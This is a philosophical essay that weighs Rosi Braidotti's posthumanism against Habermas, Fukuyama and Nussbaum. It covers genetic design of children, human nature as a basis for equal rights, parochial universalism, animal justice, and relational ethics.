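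In *A Cartography of the Posthuman*, the philosopher Tamar Sharon (2012) calls Habermas and Fukuyama "dystopic" posthumanists, Bostrom a "liberal" one and Braidotti a "radical" one. She thinks that the dystopic and liberal camps wrongly picture human beings as separate from the rest of the world, and that Braidotti's side starts from a better picture. But she cites a study of surrogate motherhood whose participants kept the idea of a natural mother but reworked it, playing down the surrogate's genetic contribution and treating the adoptive mother's wish for a child as the true origin of the birth. Similarly, people who take antidepressants often say that the drug has restored their real self.

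These people still distinguish the natural from the artificial, and they have not become disoriented now that the boundary has moved. Their behaviour counts equally against Braidotti's claim that the old distinction is outdated and Habermas's fear of what will happen when it blurs.

Sharon also finds an inconsistency in radical posthumanism. Its supporters say that power today thrives on mixture and the collapse of old oppositions, yet they recommend mixture as a way to resist that power. Braidotti recognizes the problem, since she says that global capitalism blurs the line between species to profit from them all. This means that losing a boundary is not in itself an advantage, and someone still has to show who gains from it.

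### Whether anyone is the sole author of a life

Braidotti's view of the subject implies that nobody has ever been the sole author of their own life. If that is right, a child whose parents designed her, and so became co-authors of her life, seems to lose nothing she could have had.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller thinks that posthumanists who argue in this way are attacking a position nobody holds. His *Humanism and the Mediated Self* replies to a later book by Sharon, not to Braidotti, but the point applies to both. He would be surprised if any living thinker believed in a fixed, self-contained self, and he observes that opponents of enhancement usually stress how vulnerable people are and how much they depend on one another. Habermas, for example, holds that a child becomes an individual only through relationships with others, and he calls autonomy "a precarious achievement of finite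 beings".

Habermas takes his idea of being the "author" of one's life from Kierkegaard, who described a person looking back on a life she did not choose, accepting responsibility for it and deciding how to continue. In a passage that Habermas quotes, Kierkegaard says that such a person is "his own editor". An editor works on a text that other people have mostly supplied, so Braidotti does not refute Habermas by pointing out that other people shape our lives. Habermas is asking whether one of those people may fix part of someone's life so that she cannot revise it.

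Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy raised a harder objection for Habermas. They asked why it should matter to a person whether her genes came from a designer or from her parents' choice of partner and the work of nature, since she could influence neither. Habermas answers that a person can demand a justification for a designer's choice. He adds that once editing is possible, people whose parents left their genes alone can also regard their genome as the result of a decision, and can complain of the omission. But if the mere availability of editing makes someone responsible for every genome, parents who refuse to edit cannot prevent their child from regarding her genome this way. His argument then supports a general ban much better than it supports restraint by individual parents, because only a ban takes the choice away from them.

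Braidotti has more reason to share Habermas's worry about genetic design than her remark about panic suggests. In her account of human beings and animals, a good relationship changes both sides, and neither side knows beforehand what it will become. By this measure, genetic design creates a poor relationship, because the parents alter the child before she is a particular person to them, and she cannot alter them in return. Braidotti does not draw this conclusion, but it is consistent with her idea of the relational subject.

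### Whose integrity?

Braidotti's most original objection to Habermas and Fukuyama comes in a passage that names neither of them. Writing about Dolly and OncoMouse, she says that being female makes her "structurally serviceable", and so closer to the organisms that provide organs and cells, willingly or not, than to any notion of "the inviolability and integrity of the human species". She says her sex never quite made it into full humanity, so her loyalty to that category is always negotiable.

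Habermas asks people to protect a shared understanding of themselves as free and equal. The passage implies that many people were never included in that understanding. If others have long treated women's bodies as a resource, genetic design would not be the first violation of the species' integrity, and a philosopher who sees the danger only when it affects privileged children is late to recognize it.

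Habermas concedes that repression, exploitation and the denial of political rights disfigure existing societies, but says that nobody could be scandalised by this without knowing that "these shameful conditions might also be different". On this view, past exclusion is a failure to honour equality and no reason to value it less. This is a good reply to anyone who would discard the ideal because of its history. Habermas can add that he never treated inviolability as a natural fact about human bodies. He thinks it exists only where people respect one another, so people can withhold it.

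Even so, Braidotti's different starting point let her see a gap in Habermas's book. Every edited embryo begins with an egg from a woman's body. Habermas mentions egg donation and surrogate motherhood on his opening page, but he soon narrows the subject to changes in genes, and from then on he writes mainly about the parents, the designer and the future child. He considers carefully whether the child could have consented, but hardly considers the woman who supplied the egg, though she can be asked for her consent. A defender of his position could easily include her, since she is a person with full rights by any standard he accepts.

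### From a shared nature to equal rights

None of this answers Fukuyama, who argues quite differently. Radomska (2010), writing in Polish, notes that Habermas deals mainly with normative questions about autonomy, whereas Fukuyama tries to identify human nature itself. She calls his definition of it precise and adds an ironic "sic!". Habermas implicitly rejects this approach when he says that human dignity is not "a property like intelligence or blue eyes". Braidotti discusses both men in a single paragraph, which hides this difference. Her theory is a stronger objection to Fukuyama than to Habermas, because Fukuyama's argument depends on a nature that all human beings share.

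Sharon complains that opponents of enhancement define human nature mainly by contrast with whatever threatens it. Fukuyama does offer a definition, based on what is genetically typical of the species, but he also derives equal rights from it. Some people lack language or the capacity for moral choice, and Fukuyama surely does not want to deny them rights. He could say that they have rights because they belong to a species whose typical members have these abilities. But an enhanced child of human parents would presumably belong to the species too, as would her unenhanced neighbours, so it is not clear why enhancement should change anyone's rights.

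People already differ a great deal in intelligence and health without losing their claim to equal treatment. Jefferson, whom Fukuyama cites in support of his own argument, wrote in a letter of 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property.

Fukuyama is more convincing when read as predicting how people will behave. The men who withheld rights in Jefferson's time relied on false beliefs, yet the exclusion lasted for generations. A real, measurable difference between groups would have given them a better excuse. Braidotti's history of "Man" supports this prediction. Habermas quotes a related warning from Buchanan and his co-authors, who are otherwise friendly to genetic intervention, that groups might one day use it to develop in separate directions, each with its own "nature", until they share only their ancestry.

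If that is the danger, it doesn't follow that governments must keep human nature as it is. They could instead make enhancement available to everyone, or defend equal rights on grounds that don't depend on people being alike. Fukuyama's remaining argument rests on Factor X, the human quality that he says commands respect, but he has not shown that changing one human characteristic would destroy it.

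One can reject Fukuyama's account of human nature and still want a better one. Moss (2006), in *Contra Habermas and towards a critical theory of human nature*, argues from within Habermas's own tradition that Habermas has retreated from an earlier interest in what human beings are like into a Kantian ethics of abstention, and that his remedy for liberal eugenics is worse than the eugenics itself. In *Bioethics after Posthumanism*, the theologian Elaine Graham compares Habermas and Fukuyama with Gregory Stock, a defender of genetic enhancement, and suggests thinking of humanity as "un/natural". Both Moss and Graham leave room for a human nature that technology has already helped to shape. Knowledge of such a nature can still help people judge what they need and what harms them, but it doesn't justify forbidding a change merely because it is a change.

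### A child edited for music

Suppose that two musicians have an embryo edited so that their daughter will have an exceptional ear and quick fingers. She would have been perfectly healthy anyway. The case is hypothetical, because musical ability depends on a great many genes with small effects, as well as on practice. (The scientist behind the gene-edited children born in China in 2018 had aimed at something simpler, resistance to HIV, which falls in the grey area between medicine and improvement that Habermas found so hard to divide.)

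Habermas would object, since the parents cannot presume that their daughter will want to be musical. She might want to be a swimmer. Critics asked him why she could not leave the talent unused, as other people do with talents they were born with. Habermas replied that she could call her parents to account for giving her musical talent when athletic ability would have been far more useful. They could avoid the quarrel by never telling her, but he thinks this would add deception to the original wrong, like hiding from her who her parents were.

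Habermas's argument is weakest in its comparison with upbringing. In the postscript he accepts, for the sake of argument, that parents who drill a gifted child in music or tennis before she can accept or refuse may shape her life as irrevocably as an edited gene would. He concludes that such drilling deserves the same criticism. This is consistent, but it reduces his contrast between parents who speak to a child and parents who program her to a matter of degree. The swimmer with an unused ear for music has probably lost less than a girl whose parents made her practise for four hours a day.

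He also ranks possible edits by how far they are likely to prescribe an identity. He considers properties such as hair colour the most dangerous, followed by dispositions such as docility, then talents, and finally general goods such as strength or memory. Putting hair colour first seems odd, but by his own ranking a talent for music is one of the milder cases.

Fukuyama would see little harm in making one girl musical. He would ask how many parents could afford the procedure and what would happen after several generations. He would want regulators to refuse it because it treats no illness. Nussbaum's theory requires only that the edit not push the girl, or anyone else, below the minimum. Bostrom would normally leave the decision to the parents.

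Braidotti would ask who owns the technique and who supplied the eggs, but she would not call the edit unnatural. She would probably see possessive individualism in the parents' wish to give their daughter an asset that other children lack. Her questions are good, and Habermas asks too few like them. But suppose a public clinic makes the edit without profit, the egg donors are content and the community has approved. The daughter may still object that her parents fixed their own tastes in her body, and Braidotti's questions about ownership do not address that complaint.

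The problem becomes much more serious if the parents choose docility instead of music. An obedient child might be cheerful and healthy and never complain. Braidotti, who values whatever in a person resists a fixed identity, would surely be appalled. Habermas can explain why this is wrong. The parents have shaped another person to suit themselves, without any reason to think she would have agreed, and other people may object on her behalf even if she can't. The same explanation would apply equally to a clone, or to a child whose brain was partly a machine.

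## Whether ethics needs a universal idea of the human

The objection to designing a docile child would hold for any child in any country. Nussbaum thinks ethics needs claims that apply this widely, and she bases them on an account of what all human beings can demand of one another. Braidotti suspects that people who give such an account end up describing themselves. She devotes about two pages of *The Posthuman* to Nussbaum, with a few remarks elsewhere. Nussbaum does not seem to have replied, but her books answer much of the criticism.

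### A parochial universalism?

Braidotti agrees with Nussbaum about some of the dangers of a global economy, including nationalism and American ignorance of the rest of the world, but rejects her remedy. She says that Nussbaum refuses to admit that European humanism is in crisis, treats abstract universalism as the only solid basis for compassion and respect, and ties both to American liberal individualism. She also says that Nussbaum ignores what feminists and postcolonial writers have said about the politics of location. Braidotti calls Nussbaum's universalism "paradoxically parochial" because a philosopher who forgets where she is speaking from will mistake local habits for human nature. She adds that it leaves no room to experiment with new models of the self.

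Braidotti is half right about the crisis. *Not for Profit* opens by declaring a worldwide crisis, but Nussbaum means that schools and universities are abandoning the humanities, not that humanist ideals have failed. In her view, equality is a good principle, and a colonial power that preached it while keeping slaves violated it. Paul Gilroy, whom Braidotti counts as an ally, says much the same about Europe.

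The label "American liberal individualism" fits Nussbaum poorly. She draws on Aristotle, the Stoics and Marx, and *Not for Profit* gives a prominent place to the Bengali poet and educator Rabindranath Tagore. In *Sex and Social Justice* (1999) she defends a kind of individualism based on the fact that each person has a separate life, so that food in a husband's stomach does not nourish his wife. She thinks liberals have not been individualist enough about the family, because they treated the household as a single unit and overlooked girls who got less food and medical care than their brothers. Braidotti warns that individualism "breeds egotism", but insisting that every member of a family counts does not mean recommending selfishness.

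Nussbaum also takes location into account. *Women and Human Development* (2000) begins with two working women in India. One of them, Vasanti, left a violent husband who gambled and drank. She depended on her brothers until a loan from a women's organisation allowed her to repay them. Nussbaum says that conversations in India led her to give bodily integrity, property, employment and dignity more weight on her list of capabilities. She found this odd, because Western feminists had often criticised such values as male and Western.

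In *Frontiers of Justice* she calls the list open to revision and keeps its items general, so that each country can specify them for itself. Germany may ban antisemitic agitation that the United States permits, and she thinks each country's history can justify its choice.

Other critics have put the charge of parochialism better than Braidotti does. The economist Amartya Sen, who pioneered the capabilities approach, declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities because he wanted the public to decide through discussion. The philosopher Alison Jaggar argued in *Reasoning about Well-Being* (2006) that Nussbaum keeps the authority to decide whose wishes count, since she discounts wishes that deprivation has distorted. Nussbaum cannot answer this objection by pointing to her visits to India. But a theorist who discounted no wishes would have to accept a wife's belief that she deserves less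 food than her husband.

Braidotti also says that the old humanist academy, where scholars worked patiently and without constraints, is "simply over". She finds it "elitist and nostalgic" of Nussbaum to think it survives in the American liberal arts college. These colleges are often expensive, so the charge of elitism has some force. But Nussbaum wants a liberal arts education for people who will go on to ordinary jobs. One of the first students she describes in *Cultivating Humanity* is a nineteen-year-old at a business college who discovers Socrates in a philosophy course.

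Braidotti's own model is a university open to the surrounding city. She takes it partly from an article on Chinese cities whose authors hope for communal intelligence with "a common goal of economic progress". Nussbaum wrote *Not for Profit* to stop that goal from taking over education. Braidotti also complains, in the same chapter, that universities have surrendered to economic logic, so she and Nussbaum are closer on this subject than she suggests.

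### The whale, the tiger and the robot

Braidotti complains that animal rights keep the human being as the model. This complaint fits other writers better than Nussbaum, whom Braidotti names only once in that discussion, as a liberal who agrees to pursue "species equity". In *Justice for Animals*, Nussbaum attacks what she calls the "So Like Us" approach, whose supporters seek rights for chimpanzees or elephants because they resemble people. She praises a 2016 American court ruling against a navy sonar programme, because the judges considered how the noise would disrupt whales' own way of life.

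Nussbaum's theory still involves human judgement. In *Frontiers of Justice* she asks what a zoo owes a tiger, whose nature includes killing gazelles. She thinks the tiger needs to use its predatory powers but has no claim to the gazelle's death, and reports that one zoo gave its tiger a large ball, which seemed to satisfy it. A human has decided which part of the tiger's life is worth preserving. Braidotti would be right to point this out, but someone who refuses to make such judgements cannot argue that the gazelle should be protected.

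Nussbaum and Braidotti's real disagreement is about how far moral concern extends. For Nussbaum, only sentient creatures have claims of justice, and a forest matters for the animals that live in it. Braidotti values *zoe* everywhere, and in her later book *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019) she welcomes legal standing for non-human entities. Carrigan and Porpora (2021), in *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti's Posthumanism*, reply that such standing can serve the powerful. A company might use the legal personality of its factory robots to shield itself from lawsuits over mass redundancies, and the law already treats companies as persons.

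Carrigan and Porpora accept that a possible misuse does not refute an idea. But Nussbaum can explain why a whale should have standing of its own and a robot without feelings should not. Braidotti, who counts machines as self-organising, cannot make the same distinction. She would presumably oppose the company because it pursues profit, which is a reason to distrust the company but has no bearing on what the robot is.

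### Nussbaum's case against Judith Butler

Nussbaum criticized this kind of theory in *The Professor of Parody*, her February 1999 essay in *The New Republic* on the American philosopher Judith Butler. Butler argues that people become men and women by repeatedly acting out social norms, and that they can resist these norms by repeating them differently, for instance in parody. Nussbaum found Butler's prose needlessly obscure. She also thought that Butler's followers had given up fighting for better laws on rape and wages in favor of symbolic gestures.

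Nussbaum's most important objection was that Butler praises subversion without saying which norms people ought to subvert. A student may mock conventional ideas of gender, but other people would gladly mock rules on taxes or discrimination, and Butler's theory gives no reason to stop them.

Braidotti thinks Butler treats gender as a matrix of power throughout history, which she calls "quite simply a conceptual error", and she writes far more about food, labour and animals than Butler does. But she recommends "pure dislocations of identities" as a form of subversion, so she, like Butler, has to say which dislocations are good. She also admires her teachers for risking ridicule with language that shocks established habits, whereas Nussbaum thinks a political writer should try to be understood.

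In a published reply, the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak challenged Nussbaum's claim that hungry and beaten women prefer food, schools and votes to symbolic politics, asking how a professor at a rich university could know this. Her question sums up the politics of location, and Nussbaum did have to show that she had listened to such women. Nussbaum's work with Indian women's organisations is part of the answer, though few people would doubt that hungry women want food.

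### Habermas's question to Foucault

Habermas had put a similar question to Foucault in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). Foucault studied how prisons, hospitals and schools classify people and thereby shape them. He described reforms that looked humane as more efficient methods of control, and held that knowledge and power always develop together. Habermas asked why, in that case, anyone should resist, a point he took from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who had asked why struggle is better than submission. If all standards are products of power, so are the critic's, and a critic who thinks some are not should say which and defend them. Habermas called Foucault's position "cryptonormative" because he thought Foucault relied on moral standards that his own theory did not allow him to state.

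Foucault later distinguished ordinary relations of power, in which people can still resist, from domination, in which they hardly can. This is a partial answer, since it implies that people should be free to resist.

Braidotti takes from Foucault the idea that power produces as well as restricts, and she seems open to the same charge. She calls both the relations that form a subject and the ground between human and animal "normatively neutral". Yet she condemns the "inhumane exploitation" of animals and urges universities to resist "the violence, the injustice and the vulgarity of the times".

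Braidotti can partly defend calling her position "neutral". She seems to mean that nobody should decide in advance what a good relationship between people and animals will look like, and that new norms should come from experiments people carry out together. But she rules out experiments for profit and holds people accountable for the creatures involved. She imposes these moral conditions before the experiments start, so "neutral" is the wrong word for her position.

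Braidotti also states her values openly, whereas Habermas thought Foucault hid his. In her introduction she lists social justice, respect for human decency and diversity, academic freedom and opposition to racism, and says that these ideals are "perfectly compatible with the best humanist values". She also says that her conception of the subject, unlike the postmodern one, is not anti-foundationalist, meaning that she wants a foundation for ethics and politics. Habermas could still ask how she justifies her standards.

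Braidotti does not call herself a humanist, though she admits that anti-humanists often end up defending humanist ideals. She wonders whether some residual humanism is inevitable and describes her own relation to humanism as "unresolved". Her reason is that she finds it impossible to separate the good in humanism from the bad, because self-determination "can turn to arrogance and domination". The word "can" weakens this argument, since solidarity can also turn into conformity and she does not give it up.

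Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, suggests a better description of Braidotti's position. He observes that people can criticise humanism "both with and against humanism", and that posthumanists try to get beyond humanism by working within it. He also thinks her work helps with questions of exclusion and empathy. On his account, she can use humanist values without embarrassment, but she overstates her case when she says posthumanism marks the end of the opposition between humanism and anti-humanism.

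### Relations as a source of obligations

Braidotti proposes an ethics of relation. She thinks that people who see how much they depend on others, human or not, will be more compassionate and take responsibility for how they affect those others. She contrasts this "affirmative" bond with one based on fear of a common disaster such as climate change. Her ethics of sustainability is meant to replace "the moral philosophy of rights". In a 2025 work quoted in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), she still calls for "affirmative ethics as a communal praxis".

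Dependence does not by itself create an obligation. A plantation owner depended on his slaves, and knowing this did not make him free them. By Braidotti's own account, global capitalism also makes living things depend on one another, so she needs to distinguish good relations from bad ones.

Spinoza offers her a way to do so, because he measures what is good for a being by whether it increases that being's power to act. Relationships are good or bad depending on whether they increase or reduce what those in them can do. This standard resembles Nussbaum's, but Nussbaum applies hers to individuals, asking what each person is able to do and be.

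Suppose Vasanti's family as a whole would have been better off if she had stayed with her husband and obeyed him. Nussbaum can say that Vasanti has a claim to safety that the others' gains cannot override. Braidotti would surely also want her to leave, because the marriage diminished her. But if sustainability replaces rights, Vasanti's loss seems to be just one loss to weigh against the others' gains.

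Braidotti could keep individual rights alongside her ethics of relation, and she comes close to doing so when she reports with approval the universal needs that Mies and Shiva put forward. These needs extend beyond food and shelter to health, education, dignity, affection and joy, much of which also appears in Nussbaum's list. Braidotti describes the needs as the basis for "situated claims", which is a fair description of how people come to make such claims, but the needs are still universal.

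Carrigan and Porpora complain that her later ethics is too abstract to guide anyone. She calls for a "transmutation of values" that will lead to "generative encounters", and they ask which values and which encounters she means. They also object that she claims apportioning blame can be unjust but doesn't show it. In the same book she proposes an "ontological pacifism", according to which people cannot blame their misfortunes on external circumstances alone. Carrigan and Porpora point out that politicians could use this idea to dismiss poverty as an excuse. The idea is also hard to reconcile with her demand for accountability, since holding a polluting company to account usually involves blaming it.

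They credit Braidotti with keeping a theory of the subject when many posthumanists have dropped it. She is right to insist on one, because an ethics of accountability needs someone who can answer for their actions.

### Whose humanism, and whose posthumanism?

The charge of parochialism can also be made against Braidotti. In a largely sympathetic review, *The (European) Posthuman Predicament*, Terranova (2014) notes how strongly *The Posthuman* presents Europe as the origin and subject of humanism, and asks what difference an African, Indian or Japanese posthumanism would make. Braidotti can reply that she openly speaks as a European, but acknowledging this does not broaden her perspective. She mentions the African humanism known as Ubuntu only in a footnote, and concedes that such traditions deserve more analysis than she gives them.

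Terranova also doubts that a single philosophy of living matter can be the foundation of all posthuman scholarship. The same doubt applies to ethics, because people who reject Spinoza's metaphysics lose much of Braidotti's reason for valuing *zoe*. In this respect Braidotti asks people to agree on more than Nussbaum does. Nussbaum deliberately keeps metaphysics out of her list so that Muslims, Christians and atheists can each accept it for their own reasons.

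In *Against Posthumanism*, Gare (2021) defends an older civic humanism, which arose in the self-governing cities of Renaissance Italy and aimed to educate citizens who could defend their liberty. He traces it forward to German thinkers such as Johann Gottfried Herder, who argued against imperialism. This history is evidence against any claim that humanism is inherently imperial, though Braidotti acknowledges there are many humanisms and says she is struggling mainly with one line of them.

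Much of Gare's polemic does not apply to Braidotti. He accuses posthumanists of hoping to escape the body and become immortal, which she rejects as a transhumanist fantasy. He is more persuasive when he argues that condemning dehumanising treatment requires an idea of the humanity it damages. Braidotti calls some practices inhumane, so she seems to need such an idea too.

Work in Black studies challenges both Nussbaum and Braidotti. In *Becoming Human* (2020), the literary scholar Zakiyyah Iman Jackson argues that European thinkers often counted Black people as human but placed them closest to animals. Slave codes, for example, could punish a slave as a responsible person while treating her as property. Jackson therefore disputes the familiar account in which racists simply deny that Black people are human. If she is right, recognising everyone as human does not end racism, because people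 can still rank one another within the species.

This is awkward for Nussbaum, although her list demands much more than recognition. It is at least as awkward for Braidotti, who readily compares herself with Dolly and OncoMouse. She can make the comparison as a provocation, but it is an old insult to people whose ancestors were listed beside livestock in plantation inventories. In *Outer Worlds* (2015), Jackson asks whose idea of humanity posthumanists are trying to move beyond. Braidotti has since made a slogan of the reply that "we" are all in this together but are not one and the same. She accepts that people start from very different positions, but the slogan does not cover what those who start with more owe to the rest.

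Jackson builds on the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued in 2003 that Europeans had presented their own idea of "Man" as though it stood for all human beings. Braidotti makes a very similar argument. But Wynter concluded that people need a new account of the human that includes everybody, so one can accept most of Braidotti's history of "Man" and still want a universal idea of humanity.
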